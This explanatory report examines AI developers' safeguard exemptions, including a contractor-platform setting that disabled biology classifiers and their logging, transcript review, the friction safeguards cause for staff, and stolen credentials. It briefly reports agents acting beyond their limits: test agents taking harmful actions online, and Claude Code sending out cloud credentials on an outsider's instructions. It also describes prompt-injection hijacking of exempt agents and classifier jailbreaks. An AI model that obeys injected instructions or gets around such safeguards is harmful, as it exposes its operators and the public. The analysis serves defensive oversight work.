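In February 2026 Anthropic gave these figures for users who could work without its biological and chemical weapons classifiers:

- One major life-sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions.
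- Claude Gov, the version for classified government work, had no fixed limit on users. Anthropic was willing to serve every authorised user it had the capacity for.
- All other exemptions together covered a few hundred users.

The 10,000 is a ceiling, so far fewer people at that company may have used exemptions. It is still high for a system based on individual need. Anthropic doesn't say how it reconciled the ceiling with that requirement, but a big drug company could plausibly employ thousands of people whose work involves blocked topics.

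For Claude Gov, the government does most of the vetting. Users need a US Secret or Top Secret clearance and access to the matching government network, and they can connect only from places that meet the government's security standards. Anthropic notes that millions of people hold such clearances. It describes no separate test of whether each user needs answers about biology, and relies instead on the clearance, the isolated network and the government's continuing checks on users.

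Anthropic expected to grant more exemptions over time and has since added ways to get them. Its grant programme for rare-disease research, which took applications until August 2, told applicants that projects likely to trigger the biology classifiers might be eligible for exemptions. In August, Anthropic said it was working with the US government on a programme to give life-sciences professionals its Mythos-class models, and had enrolled the first participants. The total number of exemptions is therefore probably higher than it was in February.

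The August risk report also showed that the February count was incomplete. The Next Web quotes Anthropic's admission that in February it had not considered its contractor platforms as a source of risk. The count therefore left out roughly 50,000 contractors who had worked without the classifiers, several times as many people as all the exempt commercial customers.

Anthropic judged in February that an attacker was unlikely to exploit a trusted user's exemption, "though not implausible". It has since raised its overall risk rating for this category in that period from "very low" to "low" because of the contractor gap, not a known failure in its customer vetting.

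### From invitations to applications in cybersecurity

Anthropic was stricter about hacking at first and restricted access to the whole model. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of partners for defensive security work. The programme, called Project Glasswing, was meant to find and fix weaknesses in critical software before attackers could use them.

Anthropic sold one configuration of its June model, Fable 5, to everyone and restricted only the less filtered configuration, Mythos 5. HLTH (2026), a health-industry outlet, reported that Mythos 5 was open only to Glasswing participants and selected biology researchers.

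According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams can now apply through the Cyber Verification Program for advanced hacking capabilities on Mythos 5.2, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and future models. The programme therefore covers ordinary product lines as well as the restricted Mythos line. Anthropic still describes the users of Mythos 5.2 as "a set of vetted organizations".

Anthropic charges from $8 per million input tokens (words or parts of words) for Mythos 5.2, so it has a commercial reason to approve applicants as well as a safety reason to turn some away. A developer faces a similar conflict over access for its own staff, because unfiltered models may help them work faster.

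OpenAI also lifts its hacking filters for some outsiders, including AISI. AISI is a government institute with a security team and an obvious need, so it would pass almost any check on identity or purpose, yet its test agents still took harmful actions on the live internet in July. Developers would miss this danger if their application forms covered only the people involved.

According to ai.rud.is, models as capable as Mythos 5, such as GLM 5.3, are already freely available. If so, keeping Mythos 5 from an applicant or an employee would do little to stop a determined attacker. The case for strict vetting, of staff as well as customers, is stronger in biology, where Anthropic says its tests show that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities they could not find anywhere else.

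### Which of these checks does an employee pass?

Employees pass some of the same checks as trusted outsiders when they join the company, and employment makes others unnecessary. The largest gap is that joining the company doesn't establish whether an employee needs a particular capability.

| Check | Outside applicant | Employee |
|---|---|---|
| **Identity** | Verified before approval | Also passes, when hired |
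| **Legitimate organisation** | Developer examines the applicant's organisation | Replaced by employment |
| **Information security** | Developer examines the applicant's practices | Replaced by the developer's own devices and networks |
| **Need for the capability** | Required; at Anthropic's large customers, for each person | Some developers require it for helpful-only models; no known general rule for lighter filters on ordinary models |
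| **Danger of the planned work** | One of Anthropic's criteria since November 2025 | No known equivalent |
| **Continued monitoring** | Anthropic monitors trusted customers' use | The internal monitors in Anthropic's August report look for misbehaviour by the model, not by the employee; in February it said misuse screening covered much internal traffic, but not all |
| **Withdrawal** | Developer can restore the filters | Developer can restore the filters, and can also discipline or dismiss the person |

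A developer might have an internal form with the same questions outside applicants must answer and never mention it in public, so "no known equivalent" doesn't mean that no such check exists.

The replacement for the security review is probably an improvement, because a developer can control its employees' laptops directly but has to rely partly on a customer's description of its own systems. Anthropic's protections for model weights include physical security keys, approval of individual devices, and hourly identity checks for people with privileged cloud accounts. It also rejects privileged operations from unapproved locations. A developer can require such measures of its staff, though Anthropic doesn't list them as conditions for using an unfiltered chat tool.

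### Is being hired a better test than applying?

Hiring arguably tests people more thoroughly than an application for access does. An employer can interview candidates several times, speak to people who have worked with them, and then watch their work for months. An application shows a person or organisation at one moment, mostly through documents they chose to send. Employees also have a salary and a career to lose, and colleagues may notice if someone on the billing team starts asking about viruses.

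Anthropic has sometimes treated staff involvement as a safeguard. Its fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model further, normally filters their training data for harmful material. Anthropic makes a very small number of exceptions for its less capable models, and considers them only for especially low-risk uses that involve "company personnel", presumably Anthropic's own.

Claude Gov is a larger precedent for lifting filters based on a person's status. If Anthropic accepts a government clearance instead of testing individual need, it could argue that its own hiring and security checks deserve similar trust. But the government continues to vet people who hold clearances, and Claude Gov runs on isolated networks. Neither protection may apply to employees using ordinary work tools.

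The argument against relying on employment is that hiring doesn't test whether someone needs the access. Employers want to know whether a person can do the job, will keep secrets and won't steal. A payroll engineer can meet all of these requirements and still have no need for a model that will discuss how to make a virus more dangerous.

Unneeded access adds risk even when everyone is honest, because somebody could take over any exempt account. Suppose an AI developer has 4,000 employees, 60 of whom need unfiltered answers about biology for their research. Suppose each exempt account also has a one in 10,000 chance per year of being taken over.

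- If every employee has an exemption: 4,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.4 cases a year, or one every two and a half years.
- If only the 60 researchers have one: 60 × 1/10,000 = 0.006 cases a year, or one every 167 years.

Better vetting could make up the difference only if it made each account about 67 times safer. That seems a lot to expect of a hiring process, especially since vetting does little to stop outsiders from stealing an account.

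An outsider might also take over an exempt user's agent without stealing the account. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, and an agent that reads the text follows them. The August risk report considers whether someone could use this method to make an agent with an exemption and broad internet access do weapons work. Anthropic considers it extremely unlikely that anyone would get significant help this way. According to ai.rud.is, one of its arguments is that if hijacking such agents were practical, criminals would already be doing it on a large scale to get free computing, and nobody seems to have managed it.

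This is decent evidence against large-scale attacks. It is weaker evidence against an attack on a single, carefully chosen target, because someone who wants free computing needs a steady supply of hijacked agents, while someone building a weapon might need only one that keeps working for a few weeks. A suitable agent is harder to find when fewer agents have exemptions.

Anthropic's change of policy is probably the best argument for checking whether people need an exemption as well as whether they are honest. In November 2025, it stopped granting large customers exemptions that covered the whole organisation, even though it had already checked those organisations. Such exemptions treated people as trustworthy because of who employed them. The same reasoning applies to an AI company with thousands of employees.

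A developer could easily add a need test for its staff, since they have already proved who they are and work on systems it controls. They would mainly have to explain which capability their work requires and for how long. At least two developers told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that they already restrict helpful-only models in this way. However, five months after Anthropic ended blanket exemptions for large customers, it was still using one on its contractor platforms, where a single internal-use setting switched off the biology classifiers for everyone.

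## What happened when an internal exemption reached 50,000 contractors?

AI companies pay people to talk to their models and rate the answers, then use the ratings in training. At Anthropic, much of this work happens on what the company calls human-feedback platforms, and outside vendors supply the workers.

Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers gave no protection on these platforms from May 2025, when the company introduced them, until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in section 4.5.8.2.2 of its August 2026 risk report. According to The Next Web, roughly 50,000 people had access during that period and had around 133 million exchanges with the models. Some contractors could only rate a fixed set of answers, but the vast majority could hold open-ended conversations.

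Anthropic vets customers by hand before exempting them from these classifiers, but it left the vetting of contractors to its vendors. According to the August report, as quoted by The Next Web, many vendors had no screening that could stop "even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 threat actors are individuals and small groups with limited resources who might use a model to make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic added in a footnote that, before April 2026, such a person could probably have been hired as a red-teamer by one of its vendors.

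### How one setting removed both the block and the record

When a member of the public asks a dangerous question, the safeguards normally work in this order:

1. The app sends the question to Anthropic's systems, along with settings that affect how they handle it.
2. A classifier scores the question, and later the answer, for danger.
3. If the score is too high, the system blocks the exchange.
4. The system also records the exchange as flagged, so that someone can review it.

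Requests from the human-feedback platforms carried a setting intended only for internal use. This setting turned off both blocking and recording, so a dangerous exchange would have been neither stopped nor reported to a reviewer. It isn't clear whether the classifiers still scored the conversations. The Next Web writes that they did not run, but it also quotes Anthropic saying that flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms", which suggests that they did.

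Such a setting makes sense for a few of Anthropic's own testers, but it is dangerous on a platform with 50,000 users. The testers need to see what a model would say without the classifiers. They also ask so many alarming questions that recording them all could make alerts about real attackers hard to find.

If the setting had switched off only the block or only the record, someone would probably have noticed much sooner.

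| Blocking | Recording | What someone checking the platform would find |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | Blocked exchanges, each with a matching record |
| Off | On | Records of dangerous exchanges that went through |
| On | Off | Contractors whose exchanges get blocked, but no records |
| Off | Off | No blocks and no records, as if nobody had asked anything dangerous |

The gap had also existed since the safeguards were introduced, so the classifiers had never produced any alerts on these platforms. If they had worked there for six months and then stopped, there would have been a sudden drop in alerts to notice.

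The lack of alerts should still have looked odd, because some of the contractors were red-teamers, whose job of asking for dangerous information should have triggered alerts steadily. A simple precaution would be to send a known dangerous question through every platform each day and raise an alarm if the classifier does not flag it. Mowshowitz similarly wants it to be impossible to switch off the separate system that monitors Anthropic's agents without setting off a loud alarm.

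In October 2024, Anthropic described a safeguard design with four layers: access controls, live classifiers, slower monitoring of conversations, and a rapid response to any jailbreaks it found. Each layer was supposed to catch misuse that got past the ones before it, which works only if the layers fail independently. On the contractor platforms, one setting removed both the live block and the alerts that should have reached reviewers, while weak screening by vendors undermined the access controls.

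A setting that controls classifiers would not remove refusal training, so a contractor would normally have needed a jailbreak to get dangerous answers from an ordinary released model, though trying jailbreaks was part of a red-teamer's job.

### The search through old transcripts

Anthropic had no record of flagged conversations, so it had to go back to the transcripts. It prompted Claude Sonnet 5 to look for harmful biological content and ran it over every message people had sent in the affected period. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

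| Where the transcripts came from | Flagged as high risk | Read by staff, according to The Next Web |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same infrastructure | 757 | None mentioned |
| Other deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | 62 |
| **Total** | **1,197** | **92** |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, but they found a handful of potentially dual-use conversations, meaning the information could help with either legitimate research or building a weapon. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk.

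This is good evidence that contractors were not openly using the platforms for weapons work on a large scale. If even 500 of the 50,000 contractors had done so, Sonnet 5 would probably have flagged far more than 62 transcripts outside red-teaming.

The search was also fairly likely to catch a persistent novice. If someone sent 40 harmful questions over two months, and Sonnet 5 had only a one in five chance of detecting each, the chance of missing all 40 would be 0.8^40, or about one in 7,500.

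However, that calculation assumes each question is a separate chance to catch the person. Someone careful enough to disguise one question as vaccine research would probably disguise all of them, and a model that classified the first as harmless might do the same with the rest. The search, as The Next Web describes it, covered only what people typed, whereas Anthropic's live classifiers also check answers. A message such as "What should I change in the third step?" looks harmless without the reply.

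### Where a malicious contractor could have hidden

An attacker on these platforms could best have avoided suspicion by working as a red-teamer, because red-teamers are supposed to ask for dangerous information. Anthropic writes in a footnote that an attacker could probably have done this. Yet staff read only 30 of the 378 flagged transcripts from red-teamers outside Anthropic's own teams, while they read every flagged transcript from people who were not red-teaming.

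A random sample of 30 can show that most of a group is probably harmless, but it can easily miss a few exceptions. If five of the 378 transcripts had been real attempts to get help with a weapon, the sample would have missed all five about two times in three. If only one had been, the sample would have missed it 92% of the time.

Reading all 378 would have been a modest job for a company of Anthropic's size and would have removed this doubt about the sample. Red-teamers would still have been hard to judge, because an honest one and a dishonest one might type the same question. To tell them apart, reviewers would need to know what each person had been assigned to do and whether they kept asking after the assignment ended.

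Anthropic also based its reassurance partly on most of the conversations being short. As ai.rud.is notes, this reasoning relies on the company's assumption that someone making a weapon would need repeated help over weeks. But one person can have many short conversations, and the average contractor had 2,660 exchanges.

Sorting the transcripts by person would show whether anyone had returned to the same dangerous subject week after week. Neither The Next Web nor ai.rud.is mentions anyone doing this, although Anthropic argues that it catches some attacks on its ordinary service by looking across many requests.

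Mowshowitz disputes the assumption that someone trying to make a weapon would need sustained help. He argues that the person might be stuck on only one or two problems, which a single conversation could solve. If he is right, short conversations are less reassuring, and the search had fewer chances to catch such a person.

Even a better search would have had limits. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic searched the transcripts it had retained, so it could not check any it had already deleted. It also could not tell from a transcript what someone later did with an answer.

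### The corrected risk rating

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic rated the risk that its models would help individuals or small groups get known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The gap was still open at the time, but Anthropic did not consider the contractor platforms in its rating. In August it changed the February rating to "low".

Anthropic changed the rating even though it had found no clear misuse. That is reasonable, because the rating describes how much danger there was at the time, and the gap in safeguards created a risk even if nobody exploited it. ai.rud.is also argues that an eleven-month gap in a critical safeguard is not minor, whatever the outcome.

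The Next Web and ai.rud.is report that the gap ended in April 2026 but not how Anthropic closed it. Removing the setting from the contractor platforms would fix this case, but changing it so that it could never switch off the record would also help with the next mistake, because reviewers would see dangerous conversations going through. Anthropic's footnote about vendors applies only to the period before April, which suggests that Anthropic tightened their screening or its own controls around then. Also in April, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors on the same platforms had obtained an API key, but The Next Web doesn't say whether either discovery led to the other.

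Anthropic says the gap points to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Anthropic had eleven months to find the mistake through routine checks, and the people who assessed this kind of danger for the February report had about nine. If those checks missed a gap affecting 50,000 people, they could easily miss a much smaller one.

Mowshowitz agrees that this is the right thing to worry about. He is less surprised by the mistake than by how long such mistakes last and how far they spread. If someone told him they had got past Anthropic's classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had found a route where the classifiers weren't running, rather than a jailbreak. Anthropic pays outside hackers to look for jailbreaks, but that bounty does not encourage them to look for places where the classifiers are switched off.

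Nobody outside Anthropic has published a check of the transcript review. METR has reviewed two other sections of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also supplied extensive unpublished data. Reviewers with that much access to the biological section's data could test Sonnet 5's error rate and read the remaining red-teaming transcripts. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern Anthropic, has been able to request an outside review of a risk report, but it had not done so when the August report came out.

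Anthropic says it disclosed its failures partly so that other developers would look for the same gaps in their own systems. According to The Next Web, no competitor had published anything comparable by mid-August. Competitors may have no such gaps, may not have looked, or may have looked and kept the results private.

### Do ordinary employees use the same setting?

Contractors were using a setting that Anthropic had built for its own people. The company had therefore decided at some point to run some of its internal traffic without the biology classifiers. The setting is firmer evidence for the critics than the general statements that Kwon and Casper cite.

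The review also shows that some employees worked without the classifiers. The gap covered all traffic through the human-feedback platforms, and Anthropic's own teams produced 757 (63%) of the flagged transcripts there. That share is less alarming because employees who test models for dangerous knowledge, or who collect examples for training classifiers, would produce such transcripts.

The count of 757 transcripts is a poor guide to how many employees were involved. A handful of testers could have produced all of them in a few weeks, and any number of other employees could have used the same platforms for harmless work without adding to the count, because Sonnet 5 would have had nothing to flag.

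The case also doesn't show whether the chat and coding tools that most employees use every day have the setting. If they do, Anthropic's staff generally work without the biology filters that apply to the public. If only the feedback platforms and a few research tools have it, the exemption for staff is narrow, and the accidental exemption of contractors was much larger than the intended one.

Anthropic's February statement that misuse screening runs "heavily but not universally" on internal traffic supports the narrower reading. But Anthropic wrote it before learning that the feedback platforms had no biology screening, so it did not fully know its own coverage. It may also have relied on records with gaps caused by the setting, since an internal tool with the setting would have produced no alerts, whatever its users did.

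The setting was sent with each request, so Anthropic may be able to count the requests that carried it by tool and by whether an employee or a contractor sent them. It has published the number of contractors, but no equivalent figure for employees.

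## Do safeguards slow technical staff enough that they work around them?

Stix and colleagues argued that developers have a reason to loosen safeguards for staff because safeguards make models less useful. The strength of that reason depends on the safeguard and the employee's job. For example, if Anthropic switched off its biology classifiers for every employee, a virologist would notice within the hour, but most employees never would, because the classifiers rarely block ordinary work.

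Safeguards have several drawbacks for their users. A classifier sometimes blocks a harmless request, and running it takes computing power. When an agent asks for approval before each command, its user has to stop and read. Monitoring reduces privacy, since another person may see what the user typed. Anthropic says it uses the data it keeps from its Mythos-class models only for safety, and logs every time a person looks at that data.

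### What classifiers cost

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the design behind Anthropic's weapons filters. The researchers list permitted and forbidden topics, have a helpful-only model produce examples of each, and train the classifiers on those examples.

Outside testers spent more than 3,000 hours on the prototype, by the researchers' estimate, without finding a jailbreak that worked on all ten target questions. But the prototype would also have refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which would make it impractical for office work.

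An improved version, aimed at chemical weapons, was far less intrusive. On 5,000 real conversations it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests it blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a version of the system that needed 3.5% of the computing power of the previous generation. If the previous generation added about 24% to the computing power required to run a model, the new one adds less than 1%. A simple probe monitors the main model's internal activity during every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The researchers ran this system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, and it flagged 0.05% of real queries for refusal.

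The fall from 0.38% to 0.05% probably overstates the gain in accuracy, because the 2025 team counted conversations and the 2026 team counted queries. When Cunningham and colleagues measured their own copy of the older design, it refused only 0.073% of production traffic. Their estimate of the computing saved is more reliable because they compared the systems directly.

### Two hundred requests a day

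Suppose an employee sends a model 200 requests a day and the newest classifier checks all of them.

- 200 × 0.0005 = 0.1 blocks a day, or one every ten working days

If the classifier blocks 0.05% of requests, someone who sends 200 requests a day would be blocked 23 times in a year of 230 working days. Fewer of those blocks would be mistakes, because the 0.05% includes any requests that the classifier was right to refuse. For a programmer or an accountant, this is a trivial nuisance and a poor reason to remove the filter.

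The average refusal rate hides large differences between users. If one request in 1,000 concerned pathogens and the classifier blocked half of those, it would block 0.05% of all requests. A biosecurity researcher who sent 200 requests a day, all about pathogens, would have 100 of them blocked.

The 2025 classifiers showed this pattern in chemistry. The table applies their error rates on three kinds of question to the same 200 requests.

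| Kind of request | Wrongly blocked | Blocks in 200 requests |
|---|---|---|
| School and college chemistry exam questions | 1.5% | 3 |
| Chemistry questions from ordinary chatbot users | 3.4% | 7 |
| Graduate-level chemistry exam questions | 26.05% | 52 |

Sharma and colleagues think the classifiers lacked the expertise to judge difficult chemistry, and they found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes. The newer system may not have solved the problem, because its probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a separate classifier did.

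When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, it was much worse for scientists because Anthropic had set its filters to block nearly all biology. Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions overall. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when blocked answers counted as failures, a loss of about two-fifths of its correct answers.

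A smaller test, published on the personal website seconds0, used exam questions in eight subjects. Fable 5 blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, 11 of 15 on virology and none of the 15 on computer security. Anthropic has since made the biology filter more precise, though it still covers virology.

A filter that lets security researchers ask exam questions can still stop them from doing their jobs. Anthropic intends Fable 5's classifiers to block penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission) and exploit writing, even though it describes such activities as part of security professionals' day-to-day work. The classifiers also block many lower-risk requests to leave what Anthropic calls a safety margin. A better classifier could block fewer of those lower-risk requests, but it would still block penetration testing and exploit writing, as intended.

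The weaker model that takes over blocked requests may also do worse work. On one set of agent tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% when Fable 5 did the work itself and 17.6% when its safeguards diverted responses to Claude Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the safeguards may not account for the whole difference.

### What people do when security gets in the way

Researchers studied this problem in ordinary offices long before AI agents existed. For *Users Are Not the Enemy* (1999), Anne Adams and Angela Sasse collected 139 responses to an online questionnaire about passwords, about half of them from one technology company, and interviewed 30 people at two organisations. Half of the questionnaire respondents wrote their passwords down in some form. Having many passwords and having to change them often both made this more likely. A rule meant to make passwords harder to guess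 thus led people to leave them where someone could read them.

Adams and Sasse concluded that most of these people broke rules because the rules clashed with how they worked, often without understanding what the rules protected against, and not because they were careless by nature. The evidence is self-reported, so people may have understated how often they broke rules or given flattering reasons for doing so.

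In *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Adam Beautement, Angela Sasse and Mike Wonham proposed a theory of when employees follow rules, based on interviews with 17 employees of two large companies. Employees weighed the burden of a rule against the benefit they thought it brought them and the company. They tolerated a limited amount of effort for the company's benefit, and were much less likely to comply once they reached that limit. On this theory, the burdens of unrelated rules add up, so an engineer who has spent the morning dismissing pointless prompts may be less willing to read a colleague's code carefully in the afternoon.

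Seventeen interviews can suggest that such a budget exists but not how large it is, so a developer can't use the theory to work out how many prompts are too many. The theory does suggest removing the least useful prompts first.

*Why secret detection tools are not enough* (Md Rayhanur Rahman and colleagues, 2022) examines a software company's tool that warned developers before they saved passwords or keys to the shared codebase, but let them override the warning. The researchers analysed the tool's usage data and surveyed developers who had overridden warnings. Developers classed half of the warnings as false alarms. They also overrode warnings because they were short of time, the project was not going to customers, or they thought the risk was low.

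A perfect detector would have removed the false alarms, but some developers would still have been in a hurry, so accuracy alone may not solve the problem.

Rule-breaking also seems common with AI tools. In 2023, the security company Snyk surveyed 537 people in software and security jobs, and about 80% said developers in their organisation bypassed security policies to use AI coding tools. Snyk sells products that check AI-generated code, and respondents were describing their colleagues as well as themselves, so the figure is weak evidence of how often developers do this.

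### Why people approve without reading

The right response to an approval prompt is nearly always yes. Suppose an engineer's agent requests approval 100 times a day and one request in 2,000 is harmful. The engineer will see a harmful request about once a month. Reading each request for ten seconds takes 17 minutes a day, or nearly six hours for each harmful one. An engineer who stops reading saves that time, and the habit grows stronger because nothing goes wrong on most days.

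People also pay less attention to repeated warnings without deciding to save time. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Anthony Vance and colleagues used brain scans and eye tracking to follow people who saw the same security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings declined with repetition and only partly recovered overnight. In a separate three-week experiment, people installing phone apps became less likely to heed warnings about permissions. The decline was smaller when the warnings kept changing their appearance.

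*Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Careful users would also accept most commands from an agent that mostly behaves well, so this figure doesn't prove that users approve by habit. To measure habit, a company could slip a few harmless but clearly wrong commands into the prompts and count how many its engineers approve.

Users who approve fewer actions individually may still be supervising the agent in a different way. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code automatically approved all its actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to watch the work and step in instead of checking each action first. This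 is reasonable for a bug fix, which the user can undo, but it doesn't help when a single command deletes the only copy of something.

### How far does this apply to AI developers?

Engineers at AI companies may be less likely to work around safeguards than the people in these studies, because they understand the dangers better than most office workers and some of them can repair a safeguard that annoys them. But they are also better able to bypass safeguards. No AI developer seems to have published how often its staff bypass safeguards because they slow work down.

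Most of the available evidence comes from Anthropic. The company has said that its employees' review of individual commands appeared weak, as research on habit would predict. It found a similar problem in its review of training tasks, which by spring 2026 it was producing faster than it could check. A person had to judge each task that an automatic monitor flagged, and reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and trying to make the monitor more precise.

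Reviewers with a growing backlog of flags have a reason to clear them quickly. They may also have misjudged difficult cases, and Anthropic doesn't say how much each cause contributed.

The outdated instructions that led to the deleted jobs on Anthropic's cluster show how a workaround can stay in use after the reason for it is gone. They used an option called "dangerously-skip-permissions", according to ai.rud.is. A person typing that name would see the warning in it, but the warning has no effect when an agent follows instructions written long before. Whoever wrote them probably wanted to avoid constant prompts, though Anthropic's account doesn't establish this.

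It is also unclear why Anthropic wasn't logging the employee involved. If the employee had opted out, perhaps for privacy, this would be an example of someone avoiding a safeguard because they found it burdensome. If the company had never set up the logging, the employee wasn't avoiding anything. A developer that allows opt-outs should record the reasons for them, because staff who want privacy for a conversation about their health need a different solution from staff whose logging tool keeps crashing.

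Anthropic plans controls to stop employees from "accidentally" running agents with weaker protections. These would probably have helped with the old instructions, but a control that only prevents accidents would not stop an engineer who deliberately picks the weaker setup to save an hour.

### Would better safeguards remove the conflict?

Critics could infer that the delays safeguards cause will push developers towards weaker rules for staff. Safeguards could instead become fast and accurate enough that nobody has a reason to remove them.

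The second view has good support in the case of approval prompts. Anthropic (2025) reported in *Beyond permission prompts* that running Claude Code in a sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84% in the company's own use. The agent can work freely inside the sandbox and has to ask only before acting outside it, so the remaining prompts are also more likely to deserve attention. The sandbox therefore interrupts staff less while limiting the agent more firmly.

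Claude Code's auto mode replaces many permission prompts with classifiers. In Anthropic's tests, they wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. They also miss about one in six overeager actions. Whether that is safer than asking a person depends on how carefully the person reads the prompts, and Anthropic's description of its own staff suggests that they don't read them very carefully.

Misuse classifiers have not become steadily more accurate. After Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's hacking safeguards in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had already given Fable 5 a much larger safety margin than any earlier model because it was more capable. As models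 become more dangerous, developers may use better classifiers to cover more topics, and users could then face as many blocks as before.

AI developers sometimes accept long delays to check their work. In April 2026 Anthropic froze all changes to its production training tasks for about a month so that it could rebuild and check them, and it flagged more than 10% of them for problems. The freeze was far more disruptive than a few prompts, but Anthropic's management chose it, and an individual engineer with a deadline might choose differently.

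Developers can choose an option between full filtering and none. For its Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 models, Anthropic considers "a range of account trust signals" so that it wrongly blocks fewer requests. It knows far more about its employees than about most customers, so it could remove the safety margin for them while still blocking the most dangerous requests. It could also keep recording what the classifier flags, which the setting on the contractor platforms did not do.

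Even this may not be enough for specialists. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that its protein designers had used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. The designers could hardly have done that work with Fable 5's biology filter in place, so they almost certainly had a less restricted model than the public. Their model may still have had the older, narrower classifiers for biological weapons. This is a fairly clear case of lighter filtering for staff, and it is easy to justify because the designers needed the capability for their jobs.

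Safeguards conflict most with technical staff's work when they restrict AI research itself. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* points out that Anthropic had added safeguards on the development of frontier language models, which it mentioned in the system card. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company backed down after outside researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Anthropic's research staff mainly build such models, so a perfectly accurate filter on that work would block more of their requests than an inaccurate one.

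## Can stolen staff credentials open an unrestricted model?

Lighter filters make a staff account more useful to its owner and to anyone who steals it. Most of the security measures that Anthropic has made public are designed to prevent someone from copying the model itself, rather than the theft of staff accounts.

### Stealing a model or the use of one

Someone who copies a model's weights can run it on their own computers for as long as they like, and the developer can't take the copy back. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the thief would escape the company's monitoring and safeguards, and would have the lasting access that a weapons project needs. The copy would keep its refusal training, but the thief could train that away.

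Someone who steals a login or an API key can use a helpful-only model if the account has access to one. The thief has all the account's exemptions until the developer cancels the login or key. The thief can only send requests to the model, which still runs on the developer's machines, and the developer may have a record of every request. If the account has the same filters as the public's, the thief gains little that a subscription wouldn't provide, unless the account also gives access to unreleased models.

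Using a model also requires moving far less data than stealing its weights. If the weights fill two terabytes and the developer lets only ten megabytes a second leave its secure systems, copying them out would take more than two days.

- Copying the weights: 2,000,000 MB ÷ 10 MB per second = 200,000 seconds, or about 56 hours
- Receiving 40 long answers of 10 kilobytes each: 0.4 MB ÷ 10 MB per second = 0.04 seconds

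If the developer cut the limit to one megabyte a second, copying the weights would take 23 days, but the 40 answers would still arrive in under half a second. Limits like this therefore don't stop a thief who only wants answers. Anthropic uses them and hopes they will eventually make it very difficult to remove weights before anyone notices.

Anthropic's advice to the industry on known biological weapons has a similar gap. It covers public products and stolen weights, but not a thief who questions an internal tool through an employee's account. At higher thresholds, such as models that can replace scarce weapons experts, the advice also covers "unauthorized access to or modification of models", which is broad enough to include a stolen login.

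### What each defence stops

Five of the ten security controls in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report are especially relevant to stolen staff accounts.

| Defence | What it stops | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| **Physical security key** | A thief who has the employee's password, or who lures the employee to a fake login page | Use of a session that the employee has already opened |
| **Approved devices** | A login from the thief's own computer | Activity on the employee's work laptop |
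| **Hourly re-authentication** | Long use of a stolen session | A thief who still controls the laptop when the employee logs in again |
| **Network-location checks** | Use of stolen credentials from outside approved networks | Requests from a device on an approved network |
| **Second person's approval** | One account gaining access on its own | A plausible request that a colleague approves by mistake |

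Suppose a thief copies a researcher's session token, a temporary code that proves the researcher has logged in, and tries to use it from another city. The thief doesn't need the physical key, because the researcher has already used it to log in. But the location check rejects the request because it comes from outside the approved networks. Even without that check, the token would expire within an hour, or after 30 minutes on average if it was stolen at a random moment.

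If the thief controls the researcher's work laptop, the same checks may not help. The requests come from an approved device, probably on an approved network, and the researcher renews the session every hour without knowing someone else is using it. Only the second person's approval could still block the thief. At Anthropic, an employee who wants access to model weights has to use a physical key, give a reason and get a colleague's permission, which expires automatically. A colleague who knows the researcher's work might notice that the thief's reason makes no sense.

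Keeping attackers off the laptop is therefore important. Anthropic lets only pre-approved software run on employees' devices, a measure it said in 2025 blocks less sophisticated malware.

Coding agents complicate this defence because they are approved software that can follow an outsider's instructions. Claude Code did this in Anthropic's February security exercise, when it sent out cloud credentials. A location check could have kept anyone outside from using those credentials to reach sensitive systems, but it would not stop an agent from misusing its access on the laptop.

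API keys need different protection because programs use them, often thousands of times a day. A program can't tap a hardware security key, and a colleague couldn't approve every request. Protection comes mostly from limits on where an API key works, which models it can access and how soon it expires.

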